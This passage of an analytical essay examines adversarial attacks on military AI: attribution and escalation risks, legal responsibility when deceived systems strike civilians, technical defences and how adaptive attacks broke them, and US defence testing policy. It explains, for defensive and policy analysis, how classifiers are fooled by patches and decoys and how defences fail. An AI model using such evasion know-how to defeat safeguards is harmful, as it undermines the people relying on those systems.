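Blue's conclusion will therefore depend heavily on what it already believed. Suppose that Blue's detector misses a column of launchers, and Blue thinks attacks cause 2% of such failures in peacetime but 30% in a crisis. Investigators find that the failure coincided with unusual Red troop movements, which they consider ten times as likely if Red attacked the model. Bayes' rule in odds form multiplies the two:

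- Peacetime: (0.02 / 0.98) × 10 ≈ 0.2, or a 17% chance of an attack
- Crisis: (0.30 / 0.70) × 10 ≈ 4.3, or an 81% chance of an attack

The same evidence looks like a fault in one case and an act of war in the other. The factor of ten is probably too high, because unusual troop movements are a distribution shift, which also makes failures without an attack more likely. If the coincidence is only twice as likely under attack, the chance of an attack in the crisis falls to 46%.

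Blue may mistake a software fault for an attack and retaliate, or dismiss a real attack as a fault and keep using a compromised system. Red can plausibly deny a real attack, but it also has no easy way to prove its innocence if Blue blames it for a fault.

This ambiguity is a main theme of *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a study RAND's European branch published on 29 September 2026. The study works through five scenarios and finds that the difficulty of telling an attack from a malfunction, and of identifying the attacker, can lead to miscalculation and mistrust. Cheap attack methods are also within reach of non-state groups, so the attacker may be neither of the two states in the crisis. According to RAND, even the belief that a force's AI is vulnerable can make that force less credible to enemies and allies, so Red might benefit from a rumour of such a vulnerability.

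RAND's most serious warning is that Blue might mistake an attack on its conventional forces for the start of a nuclear strike. Some states use the same command and communication systems for conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant to blind Blue's artillery could accidentally disable part of its nuclear command.

Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, worked with the office of NATO's chief scientist on *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, which draws on expert interviews, a closed workshop and scenarios. It argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that the consequences change once a force depends on the software. Speed and opacity leave more room for human error and miscalculation, and the researchers consider people more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing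 power.

| | RAND Europe | Atlantic Council |
|---|---|---|
| Is the danger new? | Attacks on AI are a risk to strategic stability in their own right | No new kind of vulnerability, but graver consequences |
| Who benefits? | Possibly the offence | People are the weakest element on any side |
| Attack or malfunction? | Hard to tell apart, so states may miscalculate | Hard to tell apart, because complex systems also fail by themselves |
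| What drives escalation? | Misattribution and shared nuclear and conventional systems | Targets, damage and casualties, whether or not AI was involved |

The claim that these attacks are not new in kind holds for stolen passwords and tampered files. It fits the printed pattern less well, because that attack needs no intrusion. The pattern also differs from traditional camouflage, because it is computed to fool a classifier and a person can usually still see the launcher.

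RAND's suggestion about the offence is also less clear than it sounds. European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI enabled military systems* supports it by observing that attacks often take less expertise and money than building the systems. But the cost of an attack should be compared with the cost of stopping it, which Blue has to pay on top of the cost of building the system. "Offence" is also ambiguous. When Red sets out decoys, it attacks Blue's software in order to protect its own launchers from Blue's missiles. Attacks on AI would favour an invader mainly if they blinded the other side's warning systems.

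The disagreement matters more for escalation. If states react to deaths and damage, as the Atlantic Council expects, a corrupted database will provoke little reaction until someone dies because of it. But a state that suddenly loses the ability to detect incoming missiles may react before anyone dies. Both studies rest on scenarios and expert judgement, and no publicly known crisis has begun with an attack on a military AI system.

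The ship case offers a small hint of how a rival might respond. China's state-run Global Times responded to the story with *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), which called for cooperation on AI safety and quoted a Fudan University scholar on the danger of putting speed before verification. But the article appeared months after the US had called off the operation. If armed Americans had boarded the ship, Beijing could have reacted very differently, whether or not Washington blamed the mistake on a chatbot.

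### Who answers when a deceived system strikes civilians?

*Is Wearing These Sunglasses an Attack?* (2024), by the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, examines how the law of armed conflict applies when one side tricks the other's system into striking the wrong target. The law places many of its duties to protect civilians on the attacker, who must verify the target and refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. If Red tricks Blue's system into hitting a bus, Blue fired the missile but Red influenced where it went, and the law does not clearly settle which of them owes the attacker's duties.

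Kwik proposes assigning legal responsibility according to foreseeable harm, so in some cases it would pass from the system's user to whoever created the countermeasure. If a pattern only hides a launcher, responsibility would probably stay with the user. The case for shifting it is stronger when someone paints the enemy's red star on civilian vehicles, as in Starck and colleagues' example, because doing so is close to choosing the victims.

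Many cases fall between these. Red might use a pattern that makes Blue's software lose the launcher, and the software then picks the lorry behind it. Whether Red could foresee that depends on how well it knew Blue's model, and Red usually has only a proxy for that model. If the test covered only what Red actually foresaw, Red would benefit from not finding out, so the test would have to cover what a careful commander in Red's place should have expected.

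Deception is usually lawful. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, expressly allows camouflage and decoys. It forbids perfidy, which includes killing or injuring an enemy by pretending to be a civilian. Red may hide a launcher under a net, but would probably break the perfidy rule if it fired at Blue troops from inside a milk lorry. How the rule applies is less clear when a pattern on a launcher makes a classifier label it "ambulance" but any person can see that it is a launcher, because the rule was written for human enemies who could believe a false claim to protection.

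Red's deception would not excuse Blue from its own duties. A commander must do what is feasible to verify a target, and courts judge that effort by the information reasonably available at the time. An officer who received a report in the standard format, with no sign that a chatbot had written it, would have a better defence than the people who let such reports circulate. Convicting anyone of deliberately attacking civilians would be harder still, because a deceived officer would not have intended to attack them.

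Kwik's approach also requires proof of deception. Blue would have a motive to blame an ordinary mistake on Red fooling its software, and outsiders could hardly check that claim without access to Blue's model and records.

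## Technical defences and what they cost

Reviewers catch some of a model's errors, but Blue would prefer a model that makes fewer. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to build one. The defences that have held up best reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, take more computing time or require extra equipment, and each works against only some of Red's methods.

### Adversarial training

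The most widely studied defence is to attack the model during its training and teach it the right answers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats this as a min–max problem, which looks for the parameters that give the lowest average penalty on the worst altered version of each training picture, rather than on the picture itself:

min_θ (1/n) · Σ max_(|δ_i| ≤ ε) L( f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i )

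Here δ_i is the change to the i-th picture, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the parameters θ fixed and use a gradient attack to find changes that raise the loss.
2. Hold the altered pictures fixed and adjust θ to lower the loss on them.

Engineers often use ten attack steps per picture. Each update then takes about 11 times as much computation as in ordinary training, because it requires ten gradients for the attack and one for the update.

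*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models with undefended ones. The hardened models' accuracy under attack was measured with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the standard tool for such tests. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, the collection of small pictures that RAND used, correctly classified 93.6% of clean pictures and 75.3% of attacked ones. The best undefended model correctly classified 99.5% of clean pictures, but an attacker who has its parameters can usually reduce such a model's accuracy to close to zero.

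The table gives averages for three sets of pictures. The last column compares each hardened model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design.

| Pictures | Largest change per pixel (of 255) | Correct on clean pictures | Correct under attack | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
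| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The newest of these models date from 2024, so later ones may do better. The attacks were also fairly mild. The transfer experiments on vision-language models allowed changes of 16 brightness steps.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often Red attacks and what it attacks. Suppose an attack always defeats the best undefended CIFAR-10 model. If every picture matters equally, the hardened model is more accurate overall once Red has altered more than about 7% of the pictures. Now suppose Blue is looking at 10,000 vehicles, and Red has disguised all 100 launchers among them. The undefended model is more accurate overall (98.5% against 93.4%) because only 1% of the pictures are under attack. But it misses every launcher, while the hardened model finds about 75. The hardened model also makes about 580 more mistakes on the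 other vehicles, which analysts have to deal with.

Blue can save computing by training with one attack step instead of ten, but the resulting model can fail completely under attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four one-step methods on CIFAR-10. The simplest had the highest clean accuracy, 84.9%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0%, while the other three kept between 36% and 42%. An engineer who looked only at clean accuracy would have picked the least robust of the four. Longer training does not reliably help. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that accuracy under attack commonly peaks and then falls as training continues, so engineers have to keep testing the model against attacks to know when to stop.

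Adversarial training also teaches a model only about the changes that step 1 searches for. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that it gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack. For example, a sticker changes a few pixels a great deal, which is unlike anything in the training of a model hardened against faint changes to every pixel. Blue can train on stickers as well, but only if it anticipates them.

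### Why so many published defences failed

Researchers have proposed many less demanding defences, but others have broken most of them, usually because the defences relied on gradient masking. This makes the model's gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding random noise or a component with sudden jumps, so attacks that follow the gradient fail. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them with a different search method. According to *MUTEN* (2021), seven of the nine defence papers at one leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on gradient masking.

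The proper test of a defence is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included such a test, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen of the recent defences they examined.

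One of the thirteen was an ensemble, a group of models that vote or average their answers. Its developers, Pang and colleagues, had trained the members to differ from one another so that one attack would not fool them all. They reported 48% accuracy under attack. Tramèr's team mostly just attacked harder:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As published, with ten steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
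| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts at each picture | 7% |
| A different type of attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated | 0% |

None of this required a new idea. The original test had stopped before the attack finished working.

Standard tools catch many such mistakes. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), when the developers of AutoAttack re-tested more than 50 defended models, most of the published figures for accuracy under attack were more than 10 points too high. But AutoAttack can miss weaknesses too, as Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. That defence makes several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines the model's predictions for them. Under AutoAttack, it kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The researchers replaced its unusual combining rule with a plain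 average, designed their attack on this simpler version, and averaged the gradient over many draws of the noise. This attack cut the real defence's accuracy to 11%.

Attackers also make mistakes. The first version of that critique contained a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the rules permitted, and one of the defence's inventors found it. The corrected figures come from only 100 test pictures, but they fit the pattern reported by Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, who write that every defence without a mathematical guarantee has eventually been broken, except those based on adversarial training.

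The attacker in these tests knows everything about the defence, whereas Red would probably know little about a classified one. A defence that works only until Red learns about it may still be useful in a short war, but Blue cannot tell when Red has learned about it. Red may not even need to, because the attack on the multi-resolution defence worked better when the critics designed it on a simplified stand-in than when they attacked the defence directly.

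### Randomised smoothing

Some defences, such as randomised smoothing, provably limit the effect of small changes to a picture. The software makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a few of the classifications.

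Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a change the vote can withstand. Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the share of noisy copies that get the winning label and p_B the share that get the runner-up. The answer cannot change as long as the total change to the picture is smaller than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

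Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If σ = 0.5 and the model calls 90% of the copies "launcher" and 10% "lorry", then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

A vote of 60% to 40% would give a radius of only 0.13, and 99% to 1% would give 1.16.

The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A budget of 0.64 lets Red change one pixel by 163 brightness steps out of 255, 100 pixels by 16 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 5 steps each. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, Red hid a launcher by changing 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each. That is a total change of 2, about three times what this guarantee covers.

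A patch is much further outside the radius of 0.64. If Red's sticker covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each by 0.5, the total change is 10, nearly 16 times the radius. Turning the launcher a few degrees or waiting for the sun to move can also change the picture by more than 0.64.

The guarantee doesn't protect against decoys, because it means only that small changes to the input won't change the answer, not that the answer is right. If a wooden launcher looks convincing, the software will call it a launcher and may certify that label with a large radius. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also mentions a "Shadow Attack" designed against certified defences. Such an attack can't disprove the theorem, so it has to exploit cases the theorem doesn't cover.

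Smoothing reduces accuracy because the model must classify very noisy pictures. The table shows results for ImageNet. The middle column counts a picture only if the model classified it correctly and there is proof that no change within the radius would alter the answer.

| Radius | Correct with a guarantee | Correct on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
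| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Smoothing is also slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each picture, which took 110 seconds on a good graphics card of the time. At that rate, certifying a minute of drone video at 30 frames per second would take 55 hours. Classifying a picture without certifying the answer took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the software then declined to answer for 12% of pictures, and an attacker could raise that share. Hardware has improved since 2019, but *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) still names speed as the method's main weakness. Smoothing is therefore better suited to a few important still pictures than to a live search.

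### Spare models, shuffled pixels and several scales

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested two ways to make Red's knowledge of a model less useful. In the first, Blue splits its training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each and deploys one of them. If Red steals that model, Blue discards it and deploys another.

The team tried this with three models on CIFAR-10. The models scored between 10% and 12% when attacked by a Red that knew neither the data nor the architecture. A single model trained on all the data scored 18% under the same attack. Each shelved model was trained on only a third of the images, so it was weaker even before the attack.

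The benefit after a theft also looks small. Blue's full model was still 8% accurate when Red had its parameters, so switching to a shelved model would gain Blue 2 to 4 points. If Red has stolen nothing, keeping models on the shelf lowers Blue's accuracy by 6 to 8 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that shelving makes sense only when a theft is very likely, and even that may overstate its value. All these scores are close to the 10% that random guessing would get.

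The second method scrambles every picture before the model receives it, both in training and in use, for example by shuffling the pixels in a secret order. Red's attacks became much less effective, however much Red knew about the model itself. But shuffling also breaks up the local patterns, such as edges and wheels, that convolutional networks rely on, and Blue's accuracy on clean pictures fell by 20%. The RAND report does not make clear whether this means 20 points or a fifth of the original 73%, so accuracy fell to either 53% or about 58%.

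The report also gives no figure for how much the attacks weakened, so the trade is hard to judge. It assumes that Red cannot copy the scrambling. If Red learned the order of the pixels, it could apply the same shuffle to its proxy and attack as before. Blue therefore has to keep the shuffle secret, and it has to accept the drawbacks every day the shuffle is in use.

RAND recommends a third measure, which it did not test, in which Blue would enlarge or shrink each picture and have separate models examine the different versions. This could help because patches on the Jeep worked only when they appeared at the right size. The failure of the multi-resolution defence suggests that this measure might fail too, but the critics of that defence could edit every pixel. A painted pattern would have to fool the models at every scale and still work when photographed. Blue would have to pay for the extra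 models and computing, and a shrunken picture may no longer show the difference between a launcher and a lorry.

### Combining sensors

RAND considers sensor fusion more promising. A printed patch that fools a camera has no effect on a radar or a radio receiver, so Red needs a separate trick for each type of sensor.

Suppose Blue has three sensors, and Red can fool each of them 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, Red fools all three in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of cases. It fools at least two of them in

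3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

of cases. How much Blue gains therefore depends on how many sensors must report a launcher before the software does. The table also assumes that each sensor wrongly flags 1% of 9,900 other vehicles.

| Rule | Launchers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 30% | 99 |
| Any one of the three is enough | 2.7% | 294 |
| Two of the three must agree | 21.6% | 3 |
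| All three must agree | 65.7% | 0 |

A majority vote removes nearly all the false alarms, but Blue then misses more than a fifth of the launchers. If Blue accepts a report from any single sensor, it misses very few launchers but gives Red three chances to plant a decoy.

These figures hold only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose instead that Red can defeat all three at once in 10% of cases, for example with a steel barn and radio silence, and that the sensors fail independently the rest of the time. Each sensor still fails 30% of the time overall, but all three now fail together in 11% of cases, about four times as often as before. Blue would not discover this by testing the sensors one at a time.

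RAND cites the ensemble paper by Pang and colleagues to support combining models, but Tramèr's team had reduced that defence's accuracy to 0% two years earlier. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a majority vote of three models that stored their numbers at different levels of precision. They attacked the average of the three models' outputs, which cut the vote's accuracy to 1.5%. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that a standard attack also found changes that fooled every model in a group with a shared architecture.

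However, all these models received the same pixels, so one altered image reached all of them. A camera and a radar receive different signals, which makes it much harder to find one trick that fools both. RAND's recommendation still holds for different sensors, but the source it cites does not support applying it to several models that share one camera.

### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Zhang and colleagues use the official investigation to show how a system with several sensors can fail even when nobody is attacking it.

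The woman was crossing at night, away from a crosswalk, with a bicycle beside her. In their account, the camera did not detect her until two seconds before the impact, and two of the three sensor systems failed to recognise her correctly. A majority vote would have failed too, because a case that is unusual for one sensor's software can be unusual for another's.

The software also seems to have relied on whichever sensor had just detected something, instead of combining data from all of them. In the last 5.6 seconds it changed its label for the woman at least six times. Each time, it treated her as a new object and deleted the record of where she had been, so it never had enough history to detect that she was walking into the car's path. It also treated any object labelled "other" as stationary.

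Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. According to RAND, the investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision. The crash is therefore better evidence of poor tracking than of correlated sensors, because the same sensors with better software would apparently have been enough to avoid it.

Red may only need to make such a system's label for a launcher flicker between "launcher", "lorry" and "barn", rather than hide the launcher. RAND recommends that Blue's software keep a running model of every object in the area and match each new detection to it by position, regardless of label. An object labelled "barn" would then stand out if it had been moving at 40 kilometres an hour a moment earlier.

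This kind of fusion requires Blue to have several sensors covering the same place at about the same time, and the software has to match their reports correctly. If the radar aircraft is busy elsewhere, Blue is back to one sensor.

### Noticing an attack

Blue can try to detect attacks that it cannot prevent. One method for speech transcribes the first half of a recording by itself and compares the result with the first half of the full transcript. For ordinary speech, the two are much the same. An attacker computes the added static for the whole recording, so the static may not work on half of it, and the two transcripts would then differ. This method was another of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated.

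Another defence deliberately plants weaknesses in a model as bait. Attack algorithms tend to find these first, and a detector flags any input that uses them. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes an attack on this defence that took two and a half hours from the first look at the code. The attack used ordinary gradient methods with a carefully chosen loss. Blue should expect Red to try to fool the detector as well as the model it protects.

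People are harder to fool with computed patterns than models are, but they need to see the original image. The philosopher David Danks points out in IEEE Spectrum that engineers are moving some of the computing onto the sensors to save memory and processing power. A drone might send home only the detections that its software flags as unusual. If it does not keep the original picture, nobody can later see a strange pattern on a launcher's roof. Keeping the pictures takes storage and sending them takes radio capacity, both of which are often scarce in war.

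False negatives are the hardest errors to notice because the software gives analysts nothing to check. Blue can have analysts look at a random sample of the pictures that the software marked as empty. If 1% of these pictures contain a launcher that Red has hidden, analysts who check 50 a day and recognise every launcher will take two days on average to find the first one. If only 0.1% do, it will take them 20 days.

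### Repairing the model

Zhang and colleagues compare the problem to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when the Allies and the Axis kept finding ways to defeat each other's radios and radars. They conclude that both sides will often fail, and that the advantage goes to the side that more quickly notices when the enemy has defeated one of its systems, withdraws that system and fields a replacement.

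They estimate how long each stage would take with AI. Noticing the attack could take almost any length of time, depending on luck, spot checks and statistical alarms. Developing a software fix or new tactics would take days to weeks. An update could then reach the field in hours, but training people in new procedures would take weeks.

Suppose Red introduces a new trick every 30 days, and Blue needs 20 days to notice it and 7 to repair the model. Blue is then vulnerable 90% of the time. Halving the repair time reduces this to 78%, while halving the time it takes to notice reduces it to 57%. If Red changed its trick every 25 days, Blue would still be repairing its model against the last one when the next arrived.

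There are also limits to how quickly Red can adapt. RAND doubts that Red would keep repainting a pattern the size of a football field if Blue could spot each version within a few days. Red can change decoys and altered radio signals more quickly, so repairing models quickly helps Blue less against them.

RAND also says that once Blue has found an attack, updating the model against that specific example is often trivial. The reflector experiment and the Go programs both support this, but the updated Go programs then lost to the next variation of the attack. One variation took less than 5% of the computing used to train the program it beat. Red could obtain that much computing, so Blue would do well to search for new variations before Red does.

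Patching a model overnight may introduce new errors. Engineers would also be training it on the latest pictures from the front, where Red controls what Blue's cameras record.

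## How defence planners have responded

To notice an attack and repair a model quickly, a force needs testers, money and someone with the authority to withdraw a system from use. Defence ministries decide whether it gets them. The American response is the best documented. Since 2019 the United States has funded research into defences and has written security rules for its defence department and suppliers. But since January 2026 it has also ordered its forces to adopt AI at a pace that leaves less time for that work.

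### DARPA's two programmes

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began the older programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) illustrated the need for it with the example of a stop sign that researchers had altered so that a car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences worked only against the particular attacks they were designed for. GARD was meant to develop defences against broad categories of attack and a theory of why models are vulnerable.

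DARPA's GARD programme was winding down by spring 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences and that the agency had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO).

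DARPA's *GARD* page lists four products that anyone can use. Armory is a platform for running repeatable tests of defences, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox contains tools for attacking and defending models, and APRICOT is a dataset for studying printed patches in real scenes. There is also a set of deliberately simple defences from Google Research for engineers to practise on. These products mostly help engineers find out whether a defence works, which is useful because many published defences failed once someone attacked them properly. However, no rule requires military programmes to use them.

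The newer programme is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes as a single 24-month effort. It aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy to expose weaknesses, and have it attack real military systems in a series of exercises. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, says nobody has a well-developed way to assess the AI systems already deployed.

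DARPA's *SABER* page states that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of battlefield AI therefore "remain largely unknown". RAND's outdoor trial with the Jeep is consistent with this assessment. DARPA is thus uncertain whether the attacks are a serious danger or a laboratory curiosity.

SABER is a small programme. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems in February 2026. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists an award to Lockheed Martin in the same month worth up to $4.7 million. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Its work should run into 2028. Together, the three contracts are worth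 up to about $12.6 million.

SABER also leaves out much of what a decision-support system contains. The red team is to assess ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that language models are out of scope and that the programme focuses on discriminative AI, which sorts inputs into categories instead of generating text. Blue may therefore learn a good deal from SABER about detectors like Maven's, but little about software that summarises reports or drafts plans.

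The Pentagon has done some red-teaming of language models. In a pilot whose results it announced in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three models for use in military medicine and reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. The pilot showed that outside testers find things developers miss. But a targeting staff could not infer much from the result, because the testers were looking for bad summaries rather than planting false reports as an enemy would.

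### Guidance that nobody has to follow

The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects classified networks, set up an AI Security Center in September 2023. The centre brings together the agency's work on protecting AI and writes advice with industry and foreign partners. Its best-known publication on this subject is the May 2025 guidance on AI data security, which it issued with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and cyber agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain.

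The guidance recommends that organisations record where their data came from, verify it with checksums and digital signatures, encrypt it and restrict access to it. According to ExecutiveGov, the guidance is addressed to federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and private firms. It is advisory, so suppliers don't have to follow it unless a contract requires them to.

Unusually for a security document, the guidance also treats data drift, a gradual form of distribution shift, as a risk. It suggests monitoring inputs and outputs and retraining on newer data. Monitoring would have caught the cruder of Red's two changes in the field hospital example but missed the subtler one, which did not change the overall frequency of moves.

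### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in January 2023, binds the department's own components. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes how it works. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before use. The Deputy Secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require manual control of the weapon.

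The directive also requires testers to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. This requirement is less well known but more relevant here, because it comes close to what Blue would need against a Red that changes its habits. However, the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It mostly excludes software that recommends a target to an officer, who then orders an ordinary gun to fire at it, even though the same error could kill the same people.

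Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The 90 days ended on 3 September.

The doctrine for choosing targets has changed too. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg account of a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but has not released. The revision says that humans initiate actions in current systems, and envisions others in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop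 for critical decisions. If practice does move towards monitoring, the decision-support software now outside Directive 3000.09 will start to resemble the weapons the directive covers.

### What Congress has ordered

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year to set defence policy. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains several sections on the security and testing of AI.

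| Section | What it requires | Whom it binds | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A policy on the cybersecurity of AI, and a review of current practice | The whole department | Policy by mid-June 2026, report by 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | A security framework, enforced through contracts | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department | Progress update by 16 June 2026 |
| 1515 | AI threats as part of cybersecurity training | Troops and civilian staff | December 2026 |
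| 1533 | A standard way to assess AI models | The whole department | Framework by June 2027, assessments by January 2028 |
| 1535 | A committee on advanced AI, including opponents' AI | Senior officials | Report by 31 January 2027 |
| 1061 | Notice to Congress of any waiver of Directive 3000.09 | The whole department | 30 days after each waiver |

The two security sections name different threats. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists tampering with models, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), supply-chain attacks and malicious code hidden in saved model files. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) adds data poisoning, insiders and theft. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* puts data poisoning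 under Section 1512, but the enacted text names it only in Section 1513. The difference matters because Section 1512 governs the department, while Section 1513 governs its contractors. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) gives the department's Chief Information Officer a year to revise the training courses.

Section 1513 reaches furthest, because it covers training data, source code and model parameters, and a company would have to comply to keep its contract. Congress also told the department to weigh better security against slower AI development, and set no deadline for the framework itself. The framework is supposed to build on the department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how contractors protect their networks. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the certification's second phase, which was due to start in November, according to an opinion article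 in the Washington Examiner, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The Pentagon says it wants to reduce the burden on firms while keeping the security.

The assessment framework in Section 1533 could do the most to improve testing, but the law does not require any assessment of a major system before January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Maven qualifies with 100,000 users, but a specialised tool that a targeting cell of 20 people uses to choose what to bomb would not. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful and consequential systems may have few users. They also found no public sign by 30 June that the department had set up the steering committee on advanced AI, which was due by 1 April, though the law does not require the department to announce it.

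Outsiders cannot easily judge progress on the rest, because the law requires most of the reports to go to congressional committees. The act for fiscal 2027 may add further requirements. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A record of past failures would help investigators tell attacks from malfunctions. The draft also contains a framework for deploying new models rapidly.

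### Speed against testing

In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, told all its components to become "AI-first". Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He ordered the CDAO to get the latest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of public release. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, alongside barriers to data sharing and contracting. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute.

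The board cannot waive Congress's orders because they are statutory. But most of them require the department to write a policy or a framework, and the department would write the detailed rules itself. The strategy's wording appears to let the board waive those rules.

There is a respectable security argument for updating models quickly. If Red will eventually defeat any fixed model, Blue does better with one it can replace fast, and Hegseth wants updates to arrive "faster than the enemy can adapt". If Red has spent a year studying a stolen model, much of that work is wasted once Blue stops using it. The strategy also requires modular systems whose parts outside firms can replace. This would make it easier to withdraw a compromised detector without shutting down the whole platform. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, made a related point at a conference in October 2026, according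 to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He said that opponents will use the technology whatever rules Washington writes, so defenders must not hold back out of fear.

Basumallik and colleagues criticise the strategy because it "seemingly prized speed above all else", and they expect that Congress will have to press the department to take tampering seriously. Lawfare notes that Hegseth, like the critics, includes secure use in his definition of responsible AI, but warns that the department may apply the assessment framework with less attention to safety than the framework's text suggests. Annett and Giordano of the National Defense University argue that the rapid spread of commercial models through the department in effect changes who holds decision-making authority. A commentary in Tech Policy Press raises concerns about dependence on Palantir,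 since the company owns Maven and the military has less reason to build the expertise to understand the system's risks.

Suppose a supplier releases a new model every 90 days, and Blue fields each one 30 days after release and uses it until it fields the next. If a red team starts testing on release day and needs 60 days, each model is in service for 30 of its 90 days before testing is finished. If the team needs 120 days, it finishes on the day Blue replaces the model, and its findings apply only to faults that the new model shares. Blue could wait for the tests before fielding each model, but in the meantime it would be using an older model that Red has had longer to study.

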